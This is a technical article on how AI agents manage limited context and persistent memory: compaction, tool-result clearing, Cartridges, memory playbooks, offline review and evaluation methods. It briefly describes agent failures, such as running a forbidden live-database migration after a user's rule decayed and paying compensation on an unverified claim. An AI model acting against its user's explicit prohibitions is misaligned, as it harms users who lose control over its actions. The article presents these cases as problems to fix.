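The summary prompt largely determines what the summary keeps. The prompt above covers failed approaches and why they failed, the user's constraints, and any promises made to the user. The default prompt for automatic compaction in the Claude API is much vaguer, calling for "the state, next steps, learnings etc." (Anthropic, *Compaction*, May 2026). Developers can write their own prompt, but it replaces the default completely, so a prompt consisting only of "preserve code snippets and variable names" also removes the instruction to include next steps.

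A good prompt for Dana's assistant would include an instruction to copy prohibitions and exact values word for word. Her remark about prices in cents takes up only about ten tokens, but the model has to recognise that it is important while summarising hours of work on something else.

### Other ways to free space

| Method | What leaves the context | What remains | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
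| Summary | The whole history | The model's account of it | The account omits a detail that matters later |
| Clearing | Old tool results | Messages and the record of each tool call | The tool can't produce the same result again |
| Folding | The steps of a finished subtask | The outcome | A side finding disappears with the steps |
| Trained compression | Whatever the model has learned to remove | Whatever helped during training | The new task differs from the training tasks |
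| Cartridge | A long text, such as a manual | A small trained component | The text changes after training |

The simplest method is to clear old tool results. The Claude API replaces each one with a placeholder, so the context still shows that the model read a file, and the model can read it again. Clearing would suit He's agent because a summary would also rewrite the instructions and reasoning, which made up less than 4% of its context.

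The default settings would suit He's agent less well. Clearing starts at 100,000 tokens and keeps the three most recent tool uses. The agent requested four documents at once, which brought the context to 166,000 tokens. Under the documented rule, the API would then remove the first document before the model had seen it. An agent that makes several calls at once needs to keep at least as many results as its largest batch.

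Clearing can also raise costs. Providers store the processed beginning of a prompt and charge less to reuse it, but if an early message changes, they must process everything after it again. Developers can therefore set the API to clear only when doing so would free some minimum number of tokens.

Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) reports an internal test of clearing on a set of search tasks. Clearing alone improved performance by 29%, and clearing combined with a memory tool, which lets the model save notes to files, improved it by 39%. If both figures are relative to the same baseline, adding the memory tool improved performance by about 8% over clearing alone (1.39 ÷ 1.29 ≈ 1.08). In a separate test with 100 turns of web search, clearing cut token use by 84% and let agents finish tasks on which they would otherwise have run out of context. The announcement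 doesn't include raw scores, the number of tasks or a result for the memory tool alone. Search tasks also favour clearing, because an agent can usually repeat a search whose results it has lost.

Folding compresses one finished subtask at a time. *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 method called Context-Folding, in which the agent opens a branch for a subtask and later replaces the whole branch with a short summary. Claude Code does something similar with subagents, which work in their own context windows and return only a summary. Folding lets the model summarise work once it knows how it turned out, whereas a token threshold may be reached in the middle of debugging. But the summary may omit details that matter later. For example, a subagent looking for the function that rounds refunds might notice that two unrelated tests are failing. If it reports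 only the function, the main agent may later blame its own changes for the failures.

Developers can also train a model to decide what to keep. Context-Folding uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for dividing a task into subtasks well and managing its context well. According to Wu and colleagues, Memory-as-Action treats edits to the context as actions and trains them together with the task, while Mem-α rewards memory operations according to how well the model later answers questions about the full history. A trained model can learn which details matter, so the developer doesn't have to list them in a prompt. But what it learns depends on the reward, so a model trained to answer questions about facts may not learn to keep prohibitions.

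### Cartridges

When many requests concern the same long text, it can be worth using much more computation to compress it. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) replace the text with a small trained component.

For each token, every layer of a Transformer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which attention uses when processing later tokens. The server keeps these in memory, in the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to process the text again. The cache grows with the text, and a Llama model with 70 billion weights needs 84 GB of memory to answer one question about a 128,000-token text.

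A Cartridge is a much shorter cache whose keys and values are trained while the model's weights stay frozen. It starts as the real cache for the first few hundred or thousand tokens of the document. If it is trained only to predict the document's text, the model can recite the document almost perfectly but does badly on other kinds of question about it.

Eyuboglu and colleagues instead have the model quiz itself. It reads a chunk of 512 to 4,096 tokens, asks a question about it and answers. Training then adjusts the Cartridge $Z$ so that the model's predictions without the chunk match its predictions with the chunk $c$ in view:

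$$\min_Z \sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid c, x_{<i})\ \|\ \pi_Z(\cdot \mid x_{<i})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the question and answer, $x_{<i}$ is the part before token $i$, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ. This is the same idea as self-distillation.

In tests on medical records, research papers and translation, Cartridges matched the quality of having the text in context while using 38.6 times less memory on average. Other compression methods, including summaries written by GPT-4o, lost quality when they shrank the text by only a factor of two. Cartridges also handled a 484,000-token textbook using a model with a 128,000-token context window. Two Cartridges trained separately on different company reports worked together without further training.

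LoRA adapters did worse than Cartridges of similar size on questions about the text and damaged unrelated knowledge more. Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 54.7% to 45.3% as the adapter grew, but only to 54.3% with the largest Cartridge.

Training one Cartridge took about 30 minutes on eight H100 chips, so it isn't practical for compacting a session whose history changes every minute. It is better suited to a manual that hundreds of people consult. The experiments used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights, and it is unclear whether larger models would show the same savings.

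### What current products do

The Claude API offers two kinds of compaction, both in beta. With compaction on demand, which Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends wherever it is available, the application requests a summary and replaces the summarized messages with the returned block. The application can keep recent turns word for word, and the agent can go on working while the API writes the summary. With the other kind, the API compacts automatically once the input reaches a threshold. In the May 2026 documentation, the threshold was 150,000 tokens by default and had to be at least 50,000.

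OpenAI also lets developers trigger compaction automatically at a threshold or request it explicitly. Its API returns the compacted history as an encrypted item that people can't read, so a developer has to test the agent to find out whether a prohibition survived. Automatic compaction saves the definitions of tools added during a conversation, but after an explicit request the developer has to supply them again or the agent loses the tools.

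Claude Code compacts its context near the limit or when the user types /compact. According to Anthropic, it then reloads most of what it loaded at startup and re-reads up to five files. The project's main instruction file therefore comes back in full, according to claudefa.st, a third-party guide. A rule attached to particular files returns only when Claude next reads a matching file. Anything the user said in the chat is kept only if the summary includes it, so Dana should put her remark about cents in the instruction file.

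In Codex, users can set both the threshold and the summary prompt. OpenAI doesn't publish the exact default thresholds, and outside estimates conflict. *Mastering Context Compaction in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, April 2026) put them at about 90% of each model's window, but *Context Compaction Theory* (Vaughan, August 2026) gave a default of about 200,000 tokens. Anyone comparing agents should therefore set the threshold explicitly. *Codex CLI Context Management Research* (lin-guanguo) reports that with models from other companies, Codex writes the summary locally and keeps all the user's messages alongside it, which would preserve Dana's remark exactly.

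### Three rounds of compaction compared with training

*Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues, May 2026) measured how much a model could still recall after repeated compaction. It compared this with consolidation, in which a system trains the same material into the model's weights overnight.

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote ten conversations between a developer and a coding assistant, each 50,000 to 65,000 tokens long, on projects such as a game, a data pipeline and a security scanner. It then wrote 1,146 questions about them. Of these, 808 were about project facts, such as a database address. Another 184 were about the developer's preferences, and 154 were about corrections, such as a Python function that turned out not to exist.

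In each of three rounds of compaction, the system summarised the conversation to a sixth of its length and then added about 60,000 tokens of new work on the same project. After each round, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered questions about the original conversation with the latest summary and new work in its context.

For consolidation, Claude Sonnet 4 read the original conversation and all three continuations and extracted facts, about 920 per project. It wrote 20 short exchanges about each fact, and the system trained a LoRA adapter for Qwen on these roughly 18,000 exchanges. Qwen then answered the questions with no conversation in its context. Training took 1.5 hours on an A100 data-centre chip or 8.2 hours on a consumer graphics card. Dennis and colleagues estimate the total cost in the cloud at about $5 per user per night.

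| Correct answers (%) | Preferences | Corrections | Project facts | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No context or training | 31.8 | 9.1 | 7.7 | 11.8 |
| Three rounds of compaction | 62.0 | 36.3 | 31.5 | 36.8 |
| Trained into weights | 94.3 | 74.6 | 78.2 | 80.4 |
| Original conversation in context | 91.1 | 93.0 | 89.3 | 90.1 |

If every round of compaction kept the same share $r$ of the knowledge, then

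$$r^3 = 0.368, \qquad r \approx 0.72$$

so 72% would remain after one round, 51% after two and 37% after three. The actual losses were far from equal. Accuracy fell from 90.1% to 43.2% in the first round, then to 36.8% over the next two. The first round kept 48% of the starting accuracy, while the later ones kept an average of 92% each.

At 72% per round, accuracy after ten rounds would be about 4%, lower than the model scores with no context. If the later rate of 92% continued, it would be about 21%. Nobody measured ten rounds, but the results suggest that a single-round test would detect most of the loss. Facts that survive one summary are probably the prominent ones that the next summary will keep too.

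Summarising may not have caused the whole first drop. The first round also added 60,000 tokens of new text, which could distract a small model. To separate the two effects, Dennis and colleagues would have needed to test the original conversation with the new text added and nothing compressed.

Consolidation scored higher in all ten conversations, by 31 to 59 points, which is enough to rule out luck within this experiment. The conversations are much weaker evidence about real developers, because one model wrote all ten as instructed. Some choices also favoured training. The same model wrote the training exchanges and the test questions, in the same two-message format, and then judged the answers. Dennis and colleagues used the test questions to choose the number of passes through the training data, although results hardly changed after the eighth pass. They took the sixfold compression from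 a blog post about Claude Code.

A bigger problem is that the experiment didn't compare training with notes. Before training, the pipeline wrote out about 920 facts per project as plain text, which an agent could have saved in a file and searched. The experiment shows that a detailed list of facts trained into weights beats a short summary in context, but the advantage may come from the list rather than the weights. A real coding agent can also reopen files and check a database address. Dennis and colleagues say that users of context-only assistants are "guaranteed" to lose most of their accumulated knowledge, but the experiment tested only what a model could answer without looking anything up.

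They also didn't measure how training affected Qwen's other abilities or its safety behaviour. This is a serious gap, given how much a model forgot when Lin and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter for it on single facts.

Compaction kept preferences much better than project facts or corrections, although the model could guess some of the preferences without any context. This difference is probably the most useful result for builders. Exact settings and fixes for past errors are therefore the first things to store outside the summary.

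### When a constraint stops guiding action

A constraint can also survive in the context and still have no effect. Suppose Dana tells the assistant at the start never to run migrations on the live database. Three hours later, a migration fails, and the error message includes a suggestion to run it again. The rule is now 90,000 tokens back, and the error message is much more recent. The assistant could repeat the rule correctly if Dana asked about it, but nothing in the current step brings it up, so the assistant runs the migration.

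Wu and colleagues at Meta call this "behavioral state decay". Agents also retry commands that have already failed and treat previously diagnosed errors as new. A longer context window doesn't fix this, because the information is already in it.

One remedy is a second agent, the memory agent, that sends reminders to the first. It reads the task description and the last eight messages and maintains a memory bank with three parts: stable facts and requirements, a record of what the first agent tried and what happened, and progress notes that the first agent never sees. At each step, the memory agent updates the bank and then either sends a short reminder or sends nothing. The reminder appears only in the next call to the first agent. In one airline task, a customer claimed Gold status, but the records showed an ordinary member. Without reminders, the first agent paid compensation based on the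 claim. With the memory agent running, it received a reminder to rely on the verified records.

Wu and colleagues tested this on the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Claude Opus 4.6 was the memory agent throughout.

| Benchmark | Agent doing the task | Tasks | Without reminders | With reminders | Extra tasks solved |
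| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Sonnet 4.5 | 85 | 37.6% | 45.9% | 7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Opus 4.6 | 85 | 43.5% | 45.9% | 2 |
| τ²-Bench | Sonnet 4.5 | 278 | 55.0% | 61.8% | 19 |
| τ²-Bench | Opus 4.6 | 278 | 66.2% | 68.7% | 7 |

All four results point in the same direction, which is encouraging, but each is uncertain. If the runs were independent, the standard error of the 8.3-point gain on Terminal-Bench would be about 7.5 points. The actual standard error is probably somewhat smaller because both versions attempted the same tasks.

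Sonnet also had help from a stronger model, Opus, at every step. On τ²-Bench, Opus alone scored 66.2%, more than Sonnet with Opus as its memory agent. For work like this, switching to the stronger model might be a better use of the money.

Another experiment casts some doubt on how much the memory itself contributed. Wu and colleagues removed the memory bank, so Opus could base its advice only on the task and recent messages. Sonnet still scored 60.8% on τ²-Bench, compared with 61.2% for the full system in that experiment. The memory system Mem0 also scored 60.8%, and a version that had to issue a reminder at every step scored 61.5%. The full system did best when all three kinds of customer service were weighted equally, but that lead depends heavily on only 50 airline tasks. There is fairly good evidence that some kind of reminder helps, but weak evidence that the agent needs to stay silent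 at some steps.

Showing Sonnet the entire memory bank at every step was less effective, at 58.6%, which fits the idea that having information in the context isn't enough.

A smaller model can learn to provide the reminders, though it may lower performance before it is trained. Wu and colleagues used Qwen3.5-27B as the memory agent for a larger Qwen model on another set of command-line tasks. Adding the untrained memory agent lowered the average reward from 0.709 to 0.693. The reward rose to 0.720 after the smaller model was trained on examples from a prompted memory agent, and to 0.734 after reinforcement learning with GRPO. On Terminal-Bench, which was not used in training, the trained version solved three more of the 85 tasks.

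### Testing an agent that compacts its context

An evaluator should run the same tasks with and without compaction, using the same model, tools and budget. Some of the tasks must fit in the context window without compaction to provide a baseline. For the runs with compaction, the evaluator can lower the compaction threshold so that the agent compacts its context on those tasks too.

The threshold largely determines how many times the agent compacts. If a task produces $N$ tokens in total, compaction starts at $T$ tokens and each summary has $S$ tokens, then for $N \geq T$ the number of rounds is about

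$$k = 1 + \left\lfloor \frac{N - T}{T - S} \right\rfloor$$

A task that produces 400,000 tokens, with 3,000-token summaries, needs two rounds of compaction at a threshold of 150,000 tokens, four at 100,000 and eight at 50,000. Inspect, an evaluation tool from the UK AI Security Institute, makes it easy to vary the threshold. UK AISI's *Compaction* gives the default as 90% of the context window. Inspect can also warn the model to save material to a memory tool before compaction, so the evaluator needs to keep the warning setting the same in every run.

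A final score may not show what compaction lost, especially if the agent can look things up again. The evaluator should plant specific facts and prohibitions early in the task, such as "prices are in cents" and "never run migrations on the live database", and later test whether the agent can state each one and whether it acts accordingly. The evaluator should ask about them on a copy of the agent, because asking in the main run would remind the agent. To test behavior, the evaluator should create a situation later in the main run where the fact or prohibition should affect what the agent does. If the agent could state one before compaction but not after, the summary probably lost it. If the agent states it correctly and then acts against it, a better summary may not help, but a reminder or a block in the harness might.

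Summaries also vary from run to run. An evaluator can save the full transcript just before compaction, generate several summaries from it and continue the task from each. Comparing the results shows how much of the difference between two agents could come from chance variation in the summaries.

The published result should include the threshold, the summary prompt, the model that wrote the summaries and the number of rounds in each run. These details also matter in tests of learning. In *Continual Learning Bench*, for example, the gains of Claude Code and Codex depended partly on what the summaries kept from earlier tasks.

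The evaluator should count the rounds of compaction from the logs rather than calculate them from the threshold. Anthropic warns that its software kit can overcount tokens when the agent uses tools that run on Anthropic's servers. In its example, the kit counts 334,400 tokens when the real context may be only 63,000, so it compacts the conversation before it reaches the 100,000-token threshold.

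## Keeping notes from one session to the next

A compaction summary lasts only as long as its session. The assistant or its harness has to write Dana's remark about cents to a memory store for it to be available on Tuesday. The note then helps only if it gets back into the context when the model needs it and the model acts on it.

### From a remark to a useful note

A note goes through a cycle of five steps, and it can fail at any of them:

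1. The agent decides that something is worth saving.
2. It writes the lesson in a form that makes sense without the original conversation.
3. A later session finds the note.
4. The model applies it to the task at hand.
5. The agent or a person corrects the note, or deletes it, once it turns out to be wrong.

To decide what to save, the assistant has to guess what future work will need. The shop's folder structure doesn't need a note, because one command lists it. But if the assistant spent an hour discovering that an obvious fix for refunds breaks the tax report, it should write that down, because nothing in the code shows it.

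An agent that writes notes during a task may save a theory that it disproves an hour later. In *Learning on the Job*, the harness therefore saves nothing to the store until the task is over and the agent has received feedback. The agent then writes one rule in the form "when this happens, do that", such as "when the tests give connection errors, start the local database". The rule "if the tests fail, restart the database" would be too general. A program checks that the rule copies important values exactly. After a failure with no correction, the agent may record only what to avoid, because it doesn't know what would have worked.

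The harness can load notes at the start of every session, search them itself, or give the agent a search tool. Searching is hard because a note may share few words with the problem it solves. Spark, the memory system in *Learning on the Job*, stores each note with a question that a future agent might ask, such as "Why can't the refund tests connect?", and mainly searches those questions.

Correcting a note requires some record of where it came from. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that stores memories as files and logs which agent and session wrote each one. Developers can undo changes, and they can give all agents a read-only company-wide store plus a separate writable store for each user. That would keep one customer's unusual preference from being applied to everyone. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the files stay on the developer's own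 infrastructure instead.

### Logs, notes, wikis and loaded text

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) studies how Claude models keep and revise what they learn between sessions. PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the study, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), lists four layers of memory.

| Layer | What it holds | How a later session uses it | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
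| Raw logs | The full record of requests, actions and results | Searches or rereads them | The useful line is hard to find |
| Curated notes | Observations, rules and plans the agent chose to keep | Opens the relevant files | A mistaken note looks like a fact |
| Linked wiki | Pages on each topic, with links between them | Follows links from page to page | Building and updating it takes a lot of computation |
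| Text loaded at the start | A short list of what most sessions need | Has it in the context already | It takes up room in every session, and a mistake in it reaches every task |

The layers work best together. Dana's assistant could start each session by loading one line, "prices are in cents; see payments.md". That file would explain which parts of the code convert to dollars, and Monday's log would show that the information came from Dana. If the assistant later finds a price in dollars, it can go back to the log to see what Dana meant, which it couldn't do if it had kept only the notes.

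### ACE's playbook

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, present ACE, which keeps its lessons in a playbook and loads all of it into the context for each task. The playbook is a list of short entries. Each has an identifier, a piece of advice, and two counters for how often the advice has helped and how often it has misled. One model plays three roles:

1. The Generator attempts a task with the playbook in its context and marks which entries were useful or misleading.
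2. The Reflector studies the attempt and any feedback, and works out what went right or wrong.
3. The Curator turns these lessons into a few new or revised entries.
4. Ordinary code, with no model involved, merges the changes into the playbook. New entries go on the end, and existing ones change in place.
5. Either after every update or only when the playbook outgrows the context window, the system looks for entries with nearly the same meaning and removes the duplicates.

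Suppose entry 12 is an instruction to start the local database before running tests, and it has been marked helpful six times and never harmful. After Dana's colleague switches the tests to an in-memory database, the harmful count starts to rise. Dana can see which entry has become harmful, and the Curator can change it without changing the others.

Small edits are meant to prevent what Zhang and colleagues call context collapse. In an earlier system, Dynamic Cheatsheet, a model rewrites the entire memory at every step. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps such as email, the memory had grown to 18,282 tokens by step 60, and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model cut the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent scored with no memory. This is one case, but any system that lets a model rewrite everything at once runs the same risk, whereas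 a bad edit in ACE damages a few entries.

With the open model DeepSeek-V3.1 in all three roles, ACE beat the methods Zhang and colleagues compared it with by an average of 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% on financial tasks. When ACE learned during the test, the agent attempted each task before updating its playbook on it, so the playbook couldn't already contain that task's answer. On AppWorld, ACE also learned without correct answers, using only signals such as whether its code ran.

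ACE did much worse in *Continual Learning Bench*, where it gained less than half as much as plain history. The tasks may explain the difference. General advice about AppWorld's apps remains useful because the apps stay the same, while some CL-Bench tasks depend on exact details that a list of strategies easily leaves out.

### Loading only part of the store

A playbook that loads in full also gets more expensive with every lesson. If each task adds $B$ tokens, then over $N$ tasks the model reads a total of

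$$\sum_{i=0}^{N-1} iB = \frac{BN(N-1)}{2}$$

tokens of memory. With 100 tokens per lesson and 1,000 tasks, that comes to about 50 million tokens. If the harness instead loaded at most 20 lessons for each task, the total would be no more than 2 million.

*Decoupling Memory from Context* (Farhat, Desmond and Kyrillidis, 2026) adapts ACE in a system called GraphMemory, which keeps ACE's three roles but stores the lessons as a network, with links between lessons that are useful together. For each question, a model reads an index of short labels and picks a few lessons to start from. A program then follows the strongest links from those lessons up to a fixed limit, and only the lessons it reaches enter the context. The Reflector assesses which links helped, and the system strengthens or weakens them accordingly.

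The tests used two financial tasks: FORMULA, which requires calculations, and FiNER, which involves labelling items in company filings. Each system built its memory from training examples, then answered new questions with the memory frozen.

| Task and model | Accuracy with no memory | With GraphMemory | With ACE | Tokens to build GraphMemory | Tokens to build ACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
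| FORMULA, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70% | 81% | 85% | 20 million | 131 million |
| FORMULA, Qwen3.8-27B | 67–69% | 84% | 83% | 8 million | 42 million |
| FiNER, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 75% | 78% | 57 million | 327 million |

Building the memory took 81% to 85% fewer tokens. On FORMULA with Haiku, the estimated cost fell from $157 to $24. Answering the test questions also took 79% to 92% fewer tokens.

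The accuracy results are less clear. FORMULA has only 200 test questions, so ACE's 4-point lead with Haiku amounts to eight questions and could be luck. On FiNER, GraphMemory used 57 million tokens with no measurable improvement in accuracy. With Haiku, it took 4.7 seconds to answer each FORMULA question, compared with 2.6 for ACE, probably because it has to choose its lessons first. Farhat and colleagues had to cap ACE's playbook at 80,000 tokens with Haiku to keep it inside the context window. ACE's accuracy levelled off or declined near the cap, so an uncapped playbook in a larger window might have done better.

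### Claude's notes on a database

Anthropic tested memory on the database task from *Continual Learning Bench*. According to PyTorchKR, every question began a new session, and only the files in a memory directory carried over. After answering each question, the agent found out the correct answer and could write notes for later questions.

| Model | Average reward with memory | Average reward without memory | Gain |
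| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5 | about 0.82 | 0.564 | about 0.26 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0.833 | 0.644 | 0.189 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.838 | 0.655 | 0.183 |

If Opus 5.5 answered every question correctly, these rewards mean that it went from 5.2 queries per question to 2.4, out of the benchmark's budget of 15. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 both had a normalised gain of 53%. Memory also narrowed the gap between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 from 0.09 to less than 0.02, which makes sense if the older model's main disadvantage was the time it took to find its way around the database.

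A separate experiment compared ways of asking models to take notes. The more advanced Claude models did better when the researchers told them only that they could take notes for later tasks and let them decide what to write, according to Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026), a Hungarian report on the study. In *Continual-ARC*, by contrast, GLM needed detailed instructions before it stored its rules in a usable form. Instructions that help a weaker model may hurt a stronger one, so developers should retest them when they change models.

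### 413 files against ten

Anthropic also gave two models a folder for notes while they played the video game *Pokémon Red*, in which the player collects badges by beating a series of opponents. After about 10,000 steps, Sonnet 3.7 had written nearly a million characters in 413 files across 225 folders and won one badge. Fable 5, released more than a year later, had written about 43,000 characters in ten files and won four badges.

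Sonnet often opened a new file for each battle, item or character. The game kept changing, so these files soon went out of date, and Sonnet spent more and more time tidying them. Qubit reports that it once spent 17 steps in a row creating and deleting files without making a move in the game. Fable saved strategies it had tried and rules it had worked out, but not its money or position, which it could read off the screen.

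This is a good illustration of what to save, but weak evidence that fewer notes caused the better result. Thomas, in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon*, points out that Anthropic describes only one game for each model. Fable is also a much stronger model and might have won more badges without any notes. To separate the two explanations, Anthropic would need to run each model with an empty folder, and perhaps give Fable Sonnet's notes.

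### Offline review

An agent rarely has time to check its old notes during a task. Offline review, which Anthropic calls dreaming, does this between sessions. When Anthropic introduced the feature for developers in May 2026, The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn* reported that it reads a memory store and up to 100 past sessions, removes duplicates and outdated entries, and writes a new store. It leaves the original unchanged, and the developer pays for the tokens it uses. Developers can apply the changes automatically or review them first, according to Techzine's *Anthropic introduces “dreaming” for Claude Managed Agents*.

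In one case from the *Pokémon* experiments, a review fixed a serious mistake in Claude's notes. The player has to cross a cave system, Mt. Moon, from west to east. A building called a Pokémon Center stands near the western entrance, but Claude had noted that it was on the eastern side. Whenever Claude left the building, it therefore believed it had already crossed the cave. It fell off the same one-way ledge three times, walked back to the previous town, and never reached Cerulean City on the other side.

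The researchers then had Claude review the same notes offline. Claude compared them with the word-for-word log of the session, found the mistake and corrected it. With the corrected note, it went straight back into the cave and reached Cerulean City in just under 2,000 steps.

This comparison also rests on a single run with each version of the notes. It is more convincing than the comparison of 413 files with ten, because the same model started from the same folder and the incorrect note directly explains the missteps. The correction was possible only because the log contained the evidence. If Dana had told the assistant the wrong currency, the log would have matched the note, and a review would have left the mistake in place.

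### A company wiki

Agents can also review old records offline and turn them into a new reference. Anthropic had agents running on Opus 5 write and revise a wiki over 128 sessions, using about 350,000 internal documents (about 420 million tokens) from Stainless, a software company it had bought in May. The researchers tested the wiki with 25 questions and measured the share of the grading criteria that the answers met.

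| What the model could use | Criteria met |
| --- | --- |
| Wiki after 2 sessions | 13% |
| Wiki after 128 sessions | 48% |
| Document search alone | 53% |
| Finished wiki and document search | 61% |

The figure for two sessions comes from IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明*, a Chinese report that also gives 54% for search alone. Adding the wiki to search reduced token use by about 20,000 per question.

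The wiki clearly improved as the agents worked on it, but after 128 sessions it was no better than searching the original documents, which contain details that any wiki has to leave out. The advantage of using both is less certain, because with only 25 questions, 8 points is about two questions.

A wiki should help most when the answer is spread over several documents, because the agents have already connected them. Portfolio's *Az emberihez hasonló „álmodással” kísérletezik az Anthropic az AI-ügynökeinél* (2026) reports a second test, on documents about company mergers. On questions that required several sources, Claude scored 87% with its wiki and 73% with direct search. PyTorchKR notes that the wiki made no clear difference in a task where one document usually contained the answer.

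### Notes that pass between models

In the results so far, models read their own notes. *Learning on the Job* also tested whether a model can use notes written by another model. The agents handled 97 customer-service tasks for a bank whose rules were spread over about 700 policy documents. Each agent attempted every task four times, going through all 97 before starting the next round. The baseline agent could search the policy documents but kept nothing between attempts.

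With the open model Mistral Large, notes based only on whether an attempt had succeeded raised the success rate to 1.6 times the baseline. When the agent also received the correct list of actions after each failure, the rate rose to 2.6 times the baseline, and the agent solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the baseline never solved. With Claude Sonnet 5, corrections raised the success rate from 24.8% to 39.7%.

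These gains are for repeated requests. A task's correction entered the store before the agent tried that task again, so the experiment partly measures whether an agent can find and follow a solution it has already seen. This helps a bank that gets the same request every week, but the experiment doesn't show that the rules help with new requests. Even with corrections, Mistral never solved 62 of those 84 tasks.

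In the transfer test, the researchers froze the notes each model had built from corrections and gave them to the other model. Mistral's success rate rose 22.4 percentage points above its own baseline with Sonnet's notes, and Sonnet's rose 6.6 points with Mistral's. On the tasks where a transfer was possible, each model turned about 31% of its earlier failures into successes, so Sonnet may have gained less because it had fewer such failures left to fix, rather than because Mistral wrote worse notes.

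A company that changes models may therefore be able to keep its memory store, but it should test the old notes with the new model first. *Learning on the Job* cites another system, MemCollab, whose developers found that notes from one model can make a second model score lower than it does with no memory, because the notes contain the first model's habits as well as facts about the task.

### When old notes do harm

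All these stores were useful while their contents were still true. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) reports an experiment in which the facts changed after the agent recorded them. An agent with append-only memory, which adds new entries and never removes old ones, scored 0.21, compared with 0.31 for an agent with no memory.

An outdated note can be worse than none because it stops the agent from checking whether things have changed. Because Dana's assistant has a note about the test database, it doesn't read the current configuration, which would show that the tests now use an in-memory one. Instead, it starts a database that nothing uses and then tries to explain why the tests still fail. In an append-only store, the old instruction may remain alongside the new one, and a search can easily return the old one because both match the question equally well.

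Whether to trust a note depends on how likely it is to be out of date. Let $p$ be the chance that the note is still true. The agent succeeds at rate $a$ if it trusts a true note, $b$ if it trusts a false one, and $c$ with no note. Trusting the note helps on average only if

$$pa + (1-p)b > c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{c-b}{a-b}$$

Suppose an agent's success rate is 90% with a true note, 10% with a false one and 60% with none. Using a note then helps only if it has more than a 62.5% chance of being true. If 5% of such facts change every week, a note that was true when written is below that level after ten weeks.

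If the agent checks a note before using it, and can recognise and ignore a false one, its success rate is $pa + (1-p)c$, which is never lower than $c$ as long as true notes help. The only drawback is the extra work of checking, which for the test database means reading one configuration file.

*When Memory Lies* (2026) measured how much outdated memories hurt agents, and how much checking those memories helps, on maps with deadly squares. In the main test with GPT-4o, agents that trusted outdated memories succeeded in 14.4% of runs and died in 74.4%, while agents with no memory succeeded in 28.8% and died in 28.0%. A filter given the list of outdated entries raised success by 18 to 24 percentage points, and a trained checker did almost as well. With Claude and Qwen models, however, agents with no memory remained competitive or safer. These maps are an extreme case, because one wrong step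 can end the run, while a coding assistant can usually try again.

Another remedy is to replace old values as new ones arrive, but this can destroy information. In *PACMI* (2026), one comparison system let a model rewrite each outdated memory in place. It scored only 0.42 on questions about earlier values, which the other methods answered almost perfectly. If a customer disputes a refund from March, the assistant needs the refund policy as it stood in March. It is better to keep the old value, mark it as replaced, and record the date.

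Rewriting notes less often also helps. *AtomMem* (2026) compared two rules for updating facts from long conversations. Rewriting a fact whenever new information about its subject came up led to 959 changes. Rewriting it only when the new information contradicted it led to 301 changes and better results on every measure. The first rule did worse on most measures than the same system with neither rule.

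### Testing an agent with a memory store

The evaluator should wipe the store before every task for the stateless baseline, and freeze it to measure the value of notes the agent already has. Each agent in a comparison needs a fresh copy of the store, or the second agent will start with the first agent's notes. Offline review has to stay off during the test unless the evaluator is measuring it too, because it can copy test answers from old transcripts into a newly wiped store.

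When the agent fails despite having a memory, the evaluator needs to know which step went wrong.

| Fault | What the evaluator finds | What to fix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing note | The store doesn't contain the lesson | The instructions for saving |
| Note not retrieved | The store contains it, but the context doesn't | Search, labels, or the text loaded at the start |
| Note not followed | The context contains it, but the model acts otherwise | The wording, a reminder, or a rule in the harness |

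Suppose a note about the test database would help with 50 tickets. The store contains the note for 45 of them, retrieval puts it into the context for 30, and the assistant follows it on 24. Better retrieval would help most, because 15 tickets are lost at that step. The evaluator can check this by adding the note to the context by hand and rerunning those 15.

Agents often fail to retrieve a note they have stored, or retrieve it and don't act on it. In *Continual-ARC*, the right rule was in GLM's store but usually didn't reach its context. In *When Does Memory Help* (2026), the harness retrieved the correct, up-to-date value in 55 hard episodes from one memory system, but the agent acted on it in only 30. Better retrieval barely changed that, so a memory system can score well on a recall test and still do little for the agent's work.

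The model also affects what the store contains. *StaleBench* (2026) ran the memory system Mem0 with two different models. When a fact changed, the larger model rewrote the old entry with the current value, while the smaller one marked the entry as updated but left the old text in place. A result for Mem0 therefore means little unless the evaluator also names the model that wrote the memories.

Test answers can get into the store legitimately, for example when the agent receives corrections. Scores on repeated tasks then measure how well the agent remembers, so the evaluator needs new tasks of the same kind to test whether it has learned something more general. The evaluator should search the store for answers to these new tasks before the test.

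Maintaining notes takes time and can introduce errors. One system in *StaleBench* took 3.1 hours to process 329 statements, about 34 seconds each, and produced some memories that no statement supported, such as that the user was "likely interested in cycling". A fair comparison includes the tokens the agent uses to write, search and review its notes as well as those it uses on the task. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, also recommends tracking how often a person has to step in.

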